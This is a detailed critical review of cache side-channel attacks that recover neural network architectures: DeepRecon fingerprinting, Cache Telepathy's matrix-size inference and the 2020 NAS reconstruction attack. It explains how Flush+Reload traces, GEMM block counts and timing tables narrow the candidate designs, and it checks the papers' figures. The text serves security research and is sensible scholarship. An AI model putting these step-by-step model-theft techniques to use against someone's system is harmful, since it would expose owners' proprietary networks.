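An attacker who suspects that the victim uses a published network can skip the reconstruction and compare the counts with those of known designs, which Hong and colleagues call fingerprinting. They recorded each of the 13 networks 50 times and trained decision trees to identify the network from its counts. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the trace has more than 60 ReLUs, in which each answer determines the next question.

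They evaluated the trees with five-fold cross-validation, dividing the observations into five parts, training a tree on four, testing it on the fifth, and repeating until each part had been used for testing. The best tree identified the network correctly every time, and the average accuracy was 90.46%. Random guessing among 13 networks would be right about 8% of the time.

Hong and colleagues conclude from the 100% result that such trees "can be perfect predictors". The average is a better estimate of how the method would do on a new trace, because an attacker can't know in advance which tree will be best. Averages were higher in some easier tests. Trees that identified only which of five families a network belonged to were right 99.38% of the time, and trees that distinguished the members of one family averaged between 98.67% and 100%. An attacker who identified the family first and the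 member second would therefore be right about 98% of the time. So the 13 networks seem to have clearly different counts, and the lower average probably comes from using a single tree to distinguish all of them.

The numbers of ReLUs, merges and convolutions were the most informative attributes for telling all 13 networks apart. Two of these counts are among those with the largest errors, but the errors need not reduce a decision tree's accuracy if it learns from observed counts. For example, if ResNet101 always appears to have about 99 merges, the tree learns to associate that count with ResNet101.

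The test shows that a single noisy trace can identify a network from a known list. It didn't cover networks outside the list, and the trees have no "none of these" output, so a company's original design would be classified as one of the listed networks, depending on its counts. A version of VGG16 with half as many filters in each layer would be classified as VGG16 because it makes the same calls. All the observations also seem to come from one machine. Hong and colleagues argue that an attacker can train the trees on a different computer, since the counts don't depend on the computer. That is true of the real number of layers, but the share of calls that an attacker misses can change with the processor and with whatever else is running.

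A closed list is more realistic when the victim has adapted a public network, because developers choose from a limited number of these. Many of their weights can be downloaded, so an attacker who identifies the original network may be able to get the frozen layers' weights without reading them from the victim's machine. Hong and colleagues add that someone who knows which layers are frozen and has part of the training data could train the remaining layers and "fully estimate" the network's weights, but they report no test of this. Training those layers separately would probably produce a network that behaves much like the victim's but has different weights in those layers.

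### Random errors and repeated ones

Hong and colleagues looked for a pattern in the errors that would let an attacker filter them out. They found none in ten runs, as the types of error and their positions changed each time. They suggest two main causes. Another program may push the monitored line out of the cache after the victim uses it but before the attacker reads it. The victim's call may also coincide with the attacker's read, in which case the attacker records a miss. Both depend on what else the computer is doing at that instant, which would explain why the errors differ between runs.

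Both causes make the attacker miss a call, so they don't explain why the attack observed 54.7 convolutions in a network that has 53, or three times the true number of merges. The extra convolution hits must come from something else, such as prefetching, another program's use of the same code, or a long call that the attacker counted twice. The search for patterns therefore seems to have covered the scattered errors but not the large, repeated ones in the appendix.

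Scattered errors are a problem mainly for an attacker who has only one trace. Yarom and Falkner had corrected their GnuPG recordings by merging pairs. Hong and colleagues recorded ten consecutive queries, but they averaged the counts instead of lining up the sequences, and the total error did not fall. It was 2.3 for VGG19 and, according to their table, 2.9 for ResNet50, although the average counts printed beside the 2.9 differ from the true counts by only 1.9. Comparing the sequences call by call might have reduced the error, since a convolution missing from one trace would usually appear in the other nine.

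### The 2018 hypothesis about inputs and weights

Hong and colleagues also tested whether a cache attacker could learn more than a network's architecture. They varied the network's inputs and weights while running TensorFlow under a code-coverage tool, which records the lines of source code that a program executes. Matrix multiplication ran the same code every time, whereas the functions GnuPG called had depended on its key.

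From this they hypothesized that no cache attack that monitors a neural network's instructions can recover its inputs or weights. To get the weights, they suggested, an attacker would need to read arbitrary parts of the victim's memory, a much more serious breach than timing a few lines of shared code.

The evidence for this hypothesis is a coverage test of one framework's matrix multiplication code, but a network also runs other code. A coverage tool also doesn't measure how long each line takes, while a Flush+Reload trace records a time for every hit. The hypothesis also leaves out attacks that monitor the victim's data instead of its instructions, because a program can run the same code but read different addresses depending on its input.

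Later work on weights fits the hypothesis. *CacheOut* (2020) describes an attack that recovered most of the weights of a small trained network by leaking the victim's data from an Intel processor, not by observing which code ran. But there is evidence against the hypothesis for inputs. Wang, Hafiz and colleagues used Flush+Reload to infer the labels of a victim's inputs, even for networks that apply the same architecture to every input, in *Stealthy Inference Attack on DNN via Cache-based Side-Channel Attacks*.

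## Reading layer sizes from matrix multiplication, 2018–2020

DeepRecon did not measure the number of filters in a convolution, their width (the kernel size), the stride (the step from one filter position to the next) or the number of outputs, or neurons, in a fully connected layer. Cache Telepathy recovers many of these values by measuring the dimensions of the matrices that a network multiplies. Yan and colleagues described it in a 2018 preprint and in a revised paper at USENIX Security in August 2020.

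### The size of each matrix

A colour image enters a network as three channels, which are grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Each filter covers a small square in every channel at once and produces one output channel, so a layer with 64 filters passes 64 channels to the next layer.

Yan and colleagues analysed convolutions that run through GEMM, where each filter is a row of one matrix and each patch of the input is a column of the other. Take a layer with c input channels and f filters, each w positions wide and w high. One filter has c × w² weights, and one patch of the input has the same number of values. If the filter stops at p positions on the input, the matrices have these sizes:

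| Matrix | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | f | c × w² |
| Unfolded input | c × w² | p |
| Output | f | p |

An attacker who learns the matrix sizes can calculate a layer's filter count and kernel width. The filter matrix has one row per filter, and the number of rows in the unfolded input divided by the number of input channels is the square of the kernel width. The first layer of a network for colour images has 3 input channels. If its filter matrix has 64 rows and its unfolded input has 27, the layer has 64 filters with a width of √(27/3) = 3. The second layer then has 64 input channels, and 576 unfolded rows would again give a width of √(576/64) = 3. Since each layer's filter count is the next layer's channel count, a mistake in one layer can carry over into the next. The calculation also assumes square filters, because a 2 × 8 filter covers as many positions as a 4 × 4 one.

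The number of positions depends on the size of the input and on padding, the border of zeros that many designs add around it. In *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, Dumoulin and Visin (2016) count the steps the filter takes across the padded input and add one for its starting position. For an input 224 wide, a filter 3 wide and one zero on each side, the output width is 224 − 3 + 2 + 1 = 224. The formula in Cache Telepathy omits the final 1 and would give 223. The error appears in both the preprint and the published paper, and Yan (2019) repeats it in her doctoral thesis, *Cache-Based Side Channels*.

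The missing 1 affects padding but not the number or width of the filters, which don't depend on p. If a layer with 3-wide filters leaves the width unchanged, the published formula gives three zeros of padding, which can't be split evenly between two sides, while the correct formula gives two. Yan and colleagues did not count padding among the possible settings, so their search-space figures don't depend on the formula.

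A stride of 2 halves the width of the output, and so does a pooling layer that reduces each 2 × 2 region to one number. The attacker can detect the reduction by comparing p in consecutive layers, but can't tell from the matrices which one caused it.

In a fully connected layer, the weight matrix has one row per input and one column per output, so its size gives the number of neurons. If a service processes several inputs as a batch, this layer handles them all in one multiplication. A convolution needs a separate multiplication for each input, so the attacker can infer the batch size from the number of consecutive identical multiplications. This count is ambiguous when neighbouring layers are identical. The last three convolutions in VGG16 are the same size, so three identical multiplications could come from three layers processing one input or from one layer processing three inputs. The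 attacker can resolve this by counting the multiplications for the first convolution, because no other layer in VGG16 has the same dimensions.

### Counting blocks

Large matrices don't fit in a processor's caches, so libraries such as OpenBLAS cut them into blocks. The library copies a block into a compact buffer and does as much work on it as possible before moving to the next. GEMM multiplies an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix. In Yan and colleagues' measurements of convolutions, m is the number of filter positions, k is the number of weights in one filter (c × w²), and n is the number of filters.

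On the test machine, OpenBLAS used blocks of 512 for m, 256 for k and 16,384 for n when multiplying double-precision numbers. Three nested loops step through the blocks, so the number of times each loop runs limits the possible size of one dimension. If the loop over m runs seven times, m must be more than 6 × 512 = 3,072 and at most 7 × 512 = 3,584.

The attacker can narrow this range by timing the iterations. OpenBLAS divides the last stretch equally between the final two iterations. With 56 × 56 = 3,136 positions, the first five iterations cover 512 each and the last two cover 288 each. If an iteration's time is proportional to its block size, a short iteration takes 288/512 = 0.5625 times as long as a full one. The attacker measures that ratio and calculates m = 5 × 512 + 2 × 0.5625 × 512 = 3,136. An error of 0.01 in the ratio changes the result by about 10.

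Yan and colleagues monitored the copying functions to count the loops. They explain in the preprint that they could not do this by monitoring the loop instructions, which lie in the same cache line or in lines very close together. For each block along k, the library copies one block of the first matrix, then copies the second matrix in narrow strips and multiplies each strip straight away. It then copies and multiplies the remaining blocks of the first matrix. The monitored lines are inside loops within the copying functions, so each call produces a cluster of hits that stands out from stray ones.

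In one printed trace, the attacker recorded one block copy, eleven strip copies and two more block copies. The three block copies mean that the loop over m ran three times. OpenBLAS's double-precision code uses strips of 24 columns, so eleven strips mean that n, the number of columns, is between 241 and 264. If the number of filters is a multiple of 64, n must be 256. Because the strips are narrow, n is the easiest dimension to measure.

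The whole pattern repeats for each block along k. The attacker counts the repetitions and compares the length of the last one with that of a full one, as for m.

### Sizes that look the same

The timing calculation fails when a dimension is at most two blocks long, because no full block is available for comparison. In the first layer of a colour-image network, k is three times the square of the kernel width, so it ranges from 3 for a width of 1 to 243 for a width of 9. With blocks of 256 along k, the loop runs once for every width in that range. Widths of 10 and 11 give 300 and 363, which OpenBLAS splits into two equal parts. Small outputs have the same problem along m, where 7 × 7 = 49 positions and 14 × 14 = 196 positions both fit in one block of 512.

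Yan and colleagues resolved many of these cases with the rule that a kernel width must be a whole number. For the third convolution in ResNet50's second module (their name for a stage of the network), they could only narrow k to between 68 and 384. They had measured 118 filters in the previous layer. If that layer feeds this one, k must be 118 times the square of the kernel width. A width of 1 gives 118, which is within the range, but a width of 2 gives 472, which is too large, so the width must be 1. The true filter count was 128, but the error was too small to change the result. If the input came from the end of the previous module instead, k would have a different value, so both possibilities remained.

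The same reasoning helped identify strides and pooling widths. The measured m was 3,072 at the end of the first module and between 524 and 1,536 at the start of the second. The ratio of the two must be a square number, and only 3,072/4 = 768 falls in that range, which means a stride or pooling width of 2. The true m for the second module was 784, or 28 × 28. Since the range extends beyond 1,024, or two blocks of 512, the networks probably ran OpenBLAS's single-precision code, with different block sizes.

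### Tests on VGG16 and ResNet50

The victim networks ran in Keras and Theano on a Dell workstation with a four-core Intel processor. The attacker and victim were ordinary programs running on different cores under the same operating system. Each network used a single thread, which helped the attacker because a library that splits a multiplication across several cores could run several copies of the pattern at once.

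Yan and colleagues checked the monitored code every 2,000 cycles with both Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe. The Flush+Reload noise was mostly isolated hits, which were easy to remove. Prime+Probe produced false signals in many consecutive intervals, partly because filling a cache set once doesn't always push out the victim's line. Because GEMM repeats so regularly, Yan and colleagues could remove these signals by discarding clusters that were too short or at unusual distances from their neighbours.

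Using Flush+Reload on OpenBLAS, Yan and colleagues measured n with negligible error in every layer they report. They also measured m and k accurately for VGG16, for ResNet50's first module and for most layers of its fourth, but got only ranges for most layers of the second and third. The VGG16 result is surprising because they state in the preprint that its measurements come from the first layer of each block, which would include the opening layer, with only 27 unfolded rows. They don't explain how they measured k precisely when it was so far below the method's stated limit.

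The attack could also recover some skip connections. Between two multiplications, a network processes one layer's output and prepares the next layer's input, which takes longer for larger arrays. If a skip connection ends there, adding its values takes extra time. In ResNet50's first module, the time between the fourth convolution's multiplication and the next one was longer than the array sizes could explain, so a skip connection had to end there. It had to come from a layer with an output of the same size, which pointed to the first convolution.

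The first convolution could not also feed the second, because in ResNet50's published design the first has 256 filters and the second has 64 unfolded rows, and √(64/256) isn't a whole number. The reconstructed connections matched the real ones, with the skip connection's convolution running first. Hong and colleagues had marked this order as an error in their TensorFlow recording. The method failed in the third and fourth modules because the operations between multiplications were too short.

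### From trillions of candidates to sixteen

Yan and colleagues measured success by how many candidate architectures remained. They allowed each convolution 32 possible filter counts (the multiples of 64 up to 2,048) and 11 kernel widths (1 to 11), for 32 × 11 = 352 settings per layer. For VGG16 they counted one layer from each of its five blocks, because the layers within a block have the same number and size of filters. They therefore started with 352⁵, or about 5.4 × 10¹², candidates.

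The initial search space for ResNet50 also includes the possible connections between layers. "Cache Telepathy" counts 4 × 2³ = 32 ways to connect the layers in a four-layer module, which gives 352⁴ × 32, or about 4.9 × 10¹¹, candidates per module. Four such modules give about 6 × 10⁴⁶ candidates.

| Candidates remaining | VGG16 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5.4 × 10¹² | 6 × 10⁴⁶ |
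| Flush+Reload, OpenBLAS | 16 | 512 |
| Prime+Probe, OpenBLAS | 16 | 512 |
| Flush+Reload, MKL | 64 | 6,144 |
| Prime+Probe, MKL | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ |

The two techniques did equally well on OpenBLAS but not on Intel's MKL. MKL's source code is not public, so Yan and colleagues worked out its functions from the compiled program and found its block sizes by enlarging a matrix until a loop ran one more time. Large matrices followed the same pattern as in OpenBLAS. For small ones, MKL uses a single loop along the longest dimension and skips the copying. The number of iterations reveals the longest dimension, but the timing reveals only the product of the other two, so a product of 4,096 could be 64 × 64 or 32 × 128.

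Prime+Probe did poorly on ResNet50 because it could not extract useful information from that single loop. Excluding the fourth module, whose matrices are small, reduces the number of candidates from 5.7 × 10¹⁵ to 41,472. Yan and colleagues wrote in the preprint that Prime+Probe was as accurate as Flush+Reload, but they reported whole-network results only for Flush+Reload. The published comparison supports that claim only for OpenBLAS. This matters because Flush+Reload needs shared pages, and the published paper states that most cloud providers disable page deduplication.

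The preprint's best-known result is narrowing the possible architectures for VGG on OpenBLAS from more than 10³⁵ to 16. The starting figure comes from treating all 13 convolutions and three fully connected layers as independent choices, with six possible sizes for each fully connected layer. The product, 352¹³ × 6³, is about 2.8 × 10³⁵, somewhat less than the 4 × 10³⁵ in the body of the preprint. But the measurements cover one layer per block, so the 16 remaining candidates apparently come from a different set of choices. The published figure of 5.4 × 10¹² makes a fairer comparison.

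Neither version lists the 16 candidates. An attacker would have 2⁴ = 16 left after determining every filter count and kernel width but not whether pooling or a stride caused each of the four size reductions between the five blocks.

An attacker still has to find the right candidate. Yan and colleagues imagine the attacker trying model extraction with one candidate after another until a copy predicts well enough. They assume each candidate takes two days of GPU time at about $3 an hour. Trying all 16 candidates for VGG16 would cost around $2,000, all 512 for ResNet50 around $74,000, and all 6,144 for ResNet50 on MKL more than $884,000. An attacker who recognised a published design among the candidates could try it first and might spend far less.

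### Assumptions about the network

The number of candidate architectures depends heavily on what the attacker assumes about filter counts. Yan and colleagues assumed multiples of 64, both to define the starting search space and to correct their measurements, for example by rounding 118 filters to 128. This works for VGG16 and ResNet50, where every convolution has a multiple of 64 filters. MobileNet's first layer has 32, so the search space would not include the correct answer. If an attacker could narrow each filter count only to a range of 24 values, five layers would allow 24⁵, or about 8 million, combinations of filter counts alone.

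Yan and colleagues describe an attacker with no prior knowledge of the network, but *Ownership Verification of DNN Architectures via Hardware Cache Side Channels* (2021) classes Cache Telepathy among methods that need to know the network's family. To measure the matrices, the attacker must know the library but not the family. The family matters when the attacker turns uncertain measurements into a short list of candidate architectures, because rules such as square kernels and filter counts in steps of 64 hold for only some designs. In 2020, Hong and colleagues used GEMM counts in an attack on unfamiliar networks.

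The attack also assumes that the victim computes convolutions with GEMM. Some libraries use other algorithms, such as Winograd's method, which needs fewer multiplications for small filters. Yan and colleagues write in the preprint that similar attacks would work on these algorithms, but they did not test this, and the published paper omits the claim.

The matrix sizes don't show which activation function a layer uses. Yan and colleagues suggest monitoring the standard mathematics library, which sigmoid and tanh functions generally use and ReLU does not. This would distinguish ReLU from sigmoid and tanh but would not tell those two apart, and they report no test of it. Liu and colleagues conclude that DeepRecon does not recover the connections between layers, and they say the same of Cache Telepathy. But the result for ResNet50's first module shows that timing can recover some of these connections,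 at least when the arrays are large.

Cache Telepathy, like DeepRecon, does not recover a network's weights, although Mohammadi and colleagues list it among attacks that recover "architecture and parameters". To get a working substitute, the attacker has to train one of the candidate architectures.

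## Rebuilding an unfamiliar network from one trace, 2020

A DeepRecon attacker needed to know a network's family to rebuild it completely, and Cache Telepathy assumed filter counts in steps of 64. In *How to 0wn NAS in Your Spare Time*, Hong and colleagues tried to reconstruct networks whose families the attacker does not know. They used the order of the victim's function calls, the time between calls, and the number of matrix multiplications, all from a recording of a single inference. They exactly reconstructed the architectures of both networks they tested, but the method doesn't recover weights.

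"NAS" stands for neural architecture search, in which a program designs the network. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) describes a search that produced a network called NASNet. A controller, itself a neural network, proposes a design. The search program trains that design, measures its accuracy on images held back from training, and uses the result to improve the controller's next proposals. To save time, the program designs only small groups of layers, called cells or blocks, and stacks copies of them. People still choose the search space, which is the set of operations the program may use and the ways it may combine them. The search may produce an architecture that nobody has published, which an attacker can't identify by fingerprinting.

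### Five stages

The attack has five stages:

1. The attacker reads the source code of the victim's framework and picks the functions to monitor, one for each type of operation.
2. On the victim's machine, the attacker records hits on those functions while the victim processes one input.
3. The attacker cleans the recording so that each operation appears once.
4. The attacker runs layers of many sizes on similar hardware and tabulates how long each takes and how many matrix multiplications it performs.
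5. The attacker generates every network that could have produced the recording, then eliminates those that conflict with the tables or produce arrays of the wrong size.

Only the second stage requires access to the victim's machine. One recording can be enough because these networks run the same operations on every input.

The cleaning stage deals with repeated hits. Each entry in the raw recording has a time and a function name, and one long convolution can produce many entries. The attacker treats hits on the same function as one call if they are close together in time. This rule could merge two real calls, but the networks in the paper usually run another operation between convolutions, so the attacker can tell when the first has ended. The attacker counts hits on GEMM rather than merging them, and assigns the total to the convolution in progress, because that number helps to reveal the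 layer's size.

### The ToyNet trace

Hong and colleagues demonstrate the recording on ToyNet, a six-operation network that takes a 32 × 32 colour image. Its first convolution turns the image's 3 channels into 10. A batch normalisation then rescales each channel. The next convolution is depthwise, so each filter covers one channel instead of all of them. Another batch normalisation follows, then a ReLU6 (a ReLU that also caps values at 6). Finally, a skip connection adds the output of the first batch normalisation.

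The cleaned trace gives the start times and GEMM counts below. The other columns are calculated from these, assuming the processor runs at 3.7 billion cycles per second.

| Operation | Start (cycles) | Cycles until the next start | Milliseconds | GEMM calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 52,230,076 | 2,000,000 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Batch normalisation | 54,230,076 | 1,370,000 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Depthwise convolution | 55,600,076 | 3,668,000 | 0.99 | 10 |
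| Batch normalisation | 59,268,076 | 612,000 | 0.17 | 0 |
| ReLU6 | 59,880,076 | 390,000 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Addition | 60,270,076 | – | – | 0 |

The time from one start to the next only approximates an operation's duration. It includes any unmonitored code that runs in between, such as code that reserves memory for the next result, and any pause in the victim's program. The attacker also detects each start only at the next check of the monitored line. The addition's duration can't be estimated this way because no monitored function follows it.

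ToyNet's two batch normalisations show how rough the approximation can be. Both process arrays of the same size, since the network later adds the output of one to an array derived from the other. Yet the first appears to take 1,370,000 cycles and the second only 612,000.

Hong and colleagues state that an operation's time is proportional to its number of multiplications, using ToyNet's convolutions as their example. But the depthwise convolution took 1.8 times as long as the first one while doing less arithmetic. Each of its filters covers one channel instead of three, so at the same kernel width it needs a third as many multiplications. The extra time probably comes from PyTorch running it as ten small matrix multiplications, one per channel, each with a fixed overhead. An attacker who calculated sizes from a simple proportion would get them wrong here. The timing tables avoid this error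 because the attacker measures each type of layer separately.

### What durations and counts add to order

The order of the calls shows that ToyNet has two convolutions but not that their types differ, because PyTorch uses the same monitored function for both. The GEMM counts and the timing distinguish them. The depthwise convolution makes 10 GEMM calls, so it has 10 channels. Batch normalisation doesn't change the number of channels, so the first convolution must also produce 10.

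The first convolution's kernel width is less certain. Hong and colleagues report that the GEMM observations fit a width of either 3 or 5. The paper's text gives the true width as 3, but the code printed beside the trace gives 1. Hong and colleagues also recorded ToyNet in TensorFlow, which uses different libraries for matrix multiplication. The operations appeared in the same order, but the observations only narrowed the number of output channels to between 0 and 24.

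### Generating the possible connections

A trace lists operations in a single sequence, even when the network branches. To find the possible branches, the attacker works backwards from the last operation and checks how many inputs each one takes. A convolution, a ReLU or a batch normalisation takes one array, so the attacker attaches it to the preceding operation. An addition takes two, so the attacker considers every way of dividing the earlier operations between two branches.

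Suppose a trace reads convolution, batch normalisation, ReLU, addition. The framework finishes one branch before starting the other, so each branch is an unbroken stretch of the trace. That leaves three ways to supply the addition's inputs:

| One branch | Other branch |
|---|---|
| Convolution | Batch normalisation, ReLU |
| Convolution, batch normalisation | ReLU |
| Convolution, batch normalisation, ReLU | Nothing (the original input) |

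If a branch contains another two-input operation, the attacker divides that branch in the same way. The attacker then combines every arrangement of one branch with every arrangement of the other. Two branches with five and four possible arrangements would give 20 candidates for that division alone, so the total grows quickly with each extra branch. Hong and colleagues report 10 candidates for ToyNet, which has a single addition.

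### Eliminating candidates by size

The attacker tests each candidate by calculating the size of the array after every operation, starting from the input. Batch normalisation and ReLU always leave the size unchanged, for example, and a transpose always swaps two dimensions. For a convolution, the attacker looks up the settings that match the recorded time and GEMM count, then calculates the output size for each. The attacker rejects a candidate if an addition would receive arrays of different sizes or if the final output has the wrong size.

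In ToyNet, this eliminates any candidate that adds the original image to the output of the ReLU6, because the image has 3 channels and the output has 10. It does not establish exactly where the skip connection begins. The real connection starts after the first batch normalisation, but if it started just before, the arrays would still match and the functions would run in the same order for the same time. To choose between two such networks, an attacker needs a further assumption about where designers place skip connections. Hong and colleagues do not report how many of ToyNet's 10 candidates remain.

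### MalConv: 20 candidates

The first full test was MalConv, a network that reads the raw bytes of a program file and estimates whether it is malicious. As *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018) explains, MalConv replaces each byte with eight numbers learned in training and passes the result to two convolutions. A sigmoid function turns one convolution's outputs into values between 0 and 1. These values gate the other convolution's outputs, so a value near 0 suppresses the matching output and a value near 1 lets it through. In Hong and colleagues' trace, the gating appears as an element-by-element multiplication.

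Each convolution receives four of the eight numbers. Hong and colleagues describe this as separating the upper and lower four bits of each byte, but the numbers are learned values, not the bits themselves. The difference doesn't affect the reconstruction, which depends only on array sizes.

The multiplication needs two inputs and comes after seven operations in the trace. Hong and colleagues' algorithm found 20 possible ways to connect the network. To test these, the researchers prepared timing tables covering 5,760 combinations of convolution settings (8 possible numbers of input channels, 8 of output channels, 10 kernel widths and 9 strides) and another 130 for fully connected layers.

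The attacker also knows that the convolutional part starts with an 8 × 2,000,000 array and that the network outputs a single number. A convolution with a kernel width and stride of 500, both in the tables, would reduce the length to (2,000,000 − 500)/500 + 1 = 4,000. In a blog post about the attack, Hong and colleagues describe choosing 128 output channels and a "kernel size" of 4,000. The tables don't include a kernel width of 4,000, so this is probably the output length.

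Only one of the 20 candidates passed, and it was correct. Hong and colleagues found no errors in its connections, as measured by graph edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one network diagram into another. The total difference between its estimated layer settings and the true values was also zero.

This result depended on the tables containing the right values. The list of channel counts jumps from 32 to 128, so a version of MalConv with 64 channels would have had no matching entry. An attacker facing a truly unfamiliar design would need more complete tables, which would take longer to prepare and probably contain more settings with similar timings.

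### ProxylessNAS-CPU: 180,224 candidates

The second network Hong and colleagues attacked, ProxylessNAS-CPU, was much larger. *ProxylessNAS* (Cai, Zhu and Han, 2018) describes a search method that adapts an image network to the hardware it will run on, and ProxylessNAS-CPU is the version for ordinary processors.

The network was too deep for Hong and colleagues to consider every way of dividing its individual operations into branches, so they searched the trace for repeated sequences that might be blocks. They assumed a block has at most nine operations, moved windows of one to nine operations along the trace, and counted how often each sequence occurred. They discarded sequences that broke the rules of the search space, such as those with an addition in the middle, and kept the most frequent remaining sequence of each length.

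| Operations in sequence | Occurrences | Sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | Convolution, batch normalisation |
| 5 | 17 | Depthwise convolution, batch normalisation, ReLU6, convolution, batch normalisation |
| 6 | 10 | The five operations above, then addition |
| 8 | 15 | Convolution, batch normalisation, ReLU6, then the five operations above |
| 9 | 8 | The eight operations above, then addition |

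The counts overlap because each nine-operation sequence contains all the shorter ones in the table. Hong and colleagues kept nine blocks, including two single operations (an average pooling and a fully connected layer). They then generated candidates from these blocks instead of from individual operations, which reduced the number of possible networks to 180,224.

The search for repeated sequences can work on ProxylessNAS even though Cai and colleagues dropped the usual rule that a network must repeat the same block, letting their architecture search choose each block separately. This step compares only the types of operation and their order, which can be the same in two blocks with different kernel widths or channel counts.

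The attacker works out the layer settings afterwards. For one depthwise convolution, the trace contained 143 GEMM calls. PyTorch makes one call per channel, and channel counts are usually even, so Hong and colleagues narrowed the number to 142 or 144. The correct number was 144. The convolution just before it produced 20 hits on a routine that copies matrix data. Hong and colleagues treat this count as proportional to the size of the multiplication, but a choice between 142 and 144 changes that size by only 1.4%, less than one hit in 20. The estimated number of channels entering the block, 24, is more helpful because 144 is six times 24, while 142 is not a multiple of it.

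The depthwise convolution ran long enough for its calls to be counted accurately. The next operation started 158.8 million cycles, or about 43 milliseconds, after the convolution did. If the 144 calls were evenly spaced, they were about 1.1 million cycles apart, hundreds of times the length of a monitoring interval. The rule about even numbers corrects an error of one call but not a larger one. If the attacker had missed three calls and counted 141, the rule would have given 140 and 142.

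The previous block gave the attacker a rough input size for the ordinary convolution at the start of the block. This left 20 to 30 possible input channels, three kernel widths and two strides, or about 60 cases to measure. The convolution after the depthwise one always has a kernel width and stride of 1 in this search space. Hong and colleagues report that these steps eliminated all but one of the 180,224 candidates, again with no error in the connections or settings.

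### How unfamiliar the networks were

Hong and colleagues conclude that an attacker can steal novel architectures without knowing which family they belong to. The MalConv result supports this better than the ProxylessNAS-CPU result. For MalConv, the attacker needed to know which framework functions to monitor, the general rules for each operation and a suitable range of layer sizes. For ProxylessNAS-CPU, the attacker also knew the search space, including the available layer types and the maximum length of a block.

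The assumed search space came from another architecture search, MnasNet. Hong and colleagues explain in an appendix that the number of layers in each MnasNet block can differ by at most one from the matching block of MobileNetV2, an earlier image network, and that the number of filters is 0.75, 1 or 1.25 times MobileNetV2's. ProxylessNAS-CPU, the victim, started from an enlarged MobileNetV2, so an attacker who knows this search space has a close description of the victim's starting point. The search space therefore favours the attacker, although the paper's elimination steps use rules about the order of operations within a block, not these layer and filter counts.

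In the blog post, Hong and colleagues describe the assumption differently, writing that the attacker knows NASNet's search space. NASNet's cells are more complicated, with five pairs of operations whose results the network adds or joins. The block rules in the paper fit MnasNet much better.

The two exact reconstructions are impressive, but Hong and colleagues report only one result for each network and no success rate over repeated recordings. All the recordings came from one Intel machine, with the victim in a virtual machine. The paper lists the monitored functions that MalConv uses, including the one for its multiplication, only for PyTorch. It presents a TensorFlow trace only for ToyNet.

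The attacker also needs the same version of the framework as the victim, because the two must share its pages of code and the timing tables are useful only if the victim's software behaves in the same way. The tables must also come from matching hardware. Hong and colleagues argue that cloud customers can get the same framework and hardware because providers recommend common frameworks and offer standard machines. They don't report testing the attack with tables from a different type of processor or with a slightly different version of the library.

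### Twelve hours against 40,000

Hong and colleagues state that their attack reconstructed ProxylessNAS-CPU in 12 CPU hours, whereas an architecture search from scratch takes 40,000 GPU hours. (The blog post's subtitle promises a theft "within an hour", without explaining the difference.) The 40,000 hours belong to NASNet, not to the network they attacked. Published costs for architecture searches vary enormously:

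| Search | Reported resources | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet, according to Zoph and colleagues | 500 GPUs for 4 days | 48,000 |
| NASNet, according to a 2019 comparison | 450 GPUs for 3 to 4 days | 32,400 to 43,200 |
| ProxylessNAS, mobile version | 200 GPU hours | 200 |
| GDAS | One GPU for less than 4 hours | Under 4 |

The comparison and the GDAS figure come from *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* (2019). A footnote by Zoph and colleagues lists NASNet's compute as 2,000 GPU hours, but 500 GPUs running for four days is 2,000 GPU days.

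In a note, Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the ProxylessNAS search took only 200 GPU hours. They add the 40,000 hours because, they argue, the 200 hours exclude the time spent finding the network the search started from, "such as NASNet". But later in the paper they write that the search started from MobileNetV2. *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* lists MobileNetV2 among the networks that human experts designed, so there was no 40,000-hour search to include.

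A figure of this size could also come from Cai and colleagues, who describe their 200 hours as 200 times fewer than MnasNet needed, which puts MnasNet at 40,000 hours. ProxylessNAS itself did not use those hours. It trains a single large network containing all the candidate operations and then removes the less useful ones.

The fairer comparison is therefore 12 CPU hours with 200 GPU hours, though a CPU hour and a GPU hour aren't equivalent. The attack still saves computing time, but far less than in the paper's comparison. An attacker who only wants a good architecture could run a new search using a method like GDAS, with less effort than getting a program onto the victim's machine. But a new search would not produce the victim's particular architecture, so the theft could still help someone who wants to craft inputs that fool that network.

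### Later attacks on searched networks

Other researchers have since used Flush+Reload on networks from architecture searches, though not to repeat the 2020 experiment. *Ownership Verification of DNN Architectures via Hardware Cache Side Channels* uses the technique to let owners check whether someone has copied their architecture. Its test ran networks generated by GDAS on a six-core Intel workstation, with newer versions of PyTorch and OpenBLAS. It monitored OpenBLAS's two matrix-copying routines, as Cache Telepathy did, rather than PyTorch's layer functions.

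In *NASPY*, Lou, Guo and colleagues (2022) criticised the 2020 attack's need for an identical framework version as impractical. They also doubted that attackers could estimate array sizes accurately enough outside the laboratory, and considered ProxylessNAS-CPU too small and simple to represent current searches. Their own attack monitors only the two copying routines, so the attacker doesn't need to know the framework but must still share the matrix library with the victim.

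Lou and colleagues trained a neural network to interpret the trace instead of writing rules for it. They generated 10,000 random architectures, recorded each one with Flush+Reload, and used 80% of the recordings for training. A raw recording had more than five million intervals, so they kept only those with a hit, along with the time since the previous hit, which left about 5,000 entries. Pooling layers and skip connections never call the matrix library, so the neural network had to infer them from the time between hits.

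Lou and colleagues then tested the method on 30 new networks, ten from each of three search methods. They measured error as the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the predicted sequence, divided by the length of the true sequence. The better of their two models had an average error of 3.2%, and the other, a transformer, had 11.3%. When they added 30% random noise to the traces, the errors rose to 11.5% and 20.8%. The better model recovered most layer settings with about 98% accuracy, but it could not determine the size of pooling regions. Lou and colleagues suggest guessing that size from common values.

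These error rates are better evidence of the attack's reliability than two perfect reconstructions are, because they cover 30 networks and some deliberate noise. However, all the recordings came from one version of PyTorch and one of OpenBLAS. Lou and colleagues rescaled the times so that the model might work on other machines, but they don't report testing this.

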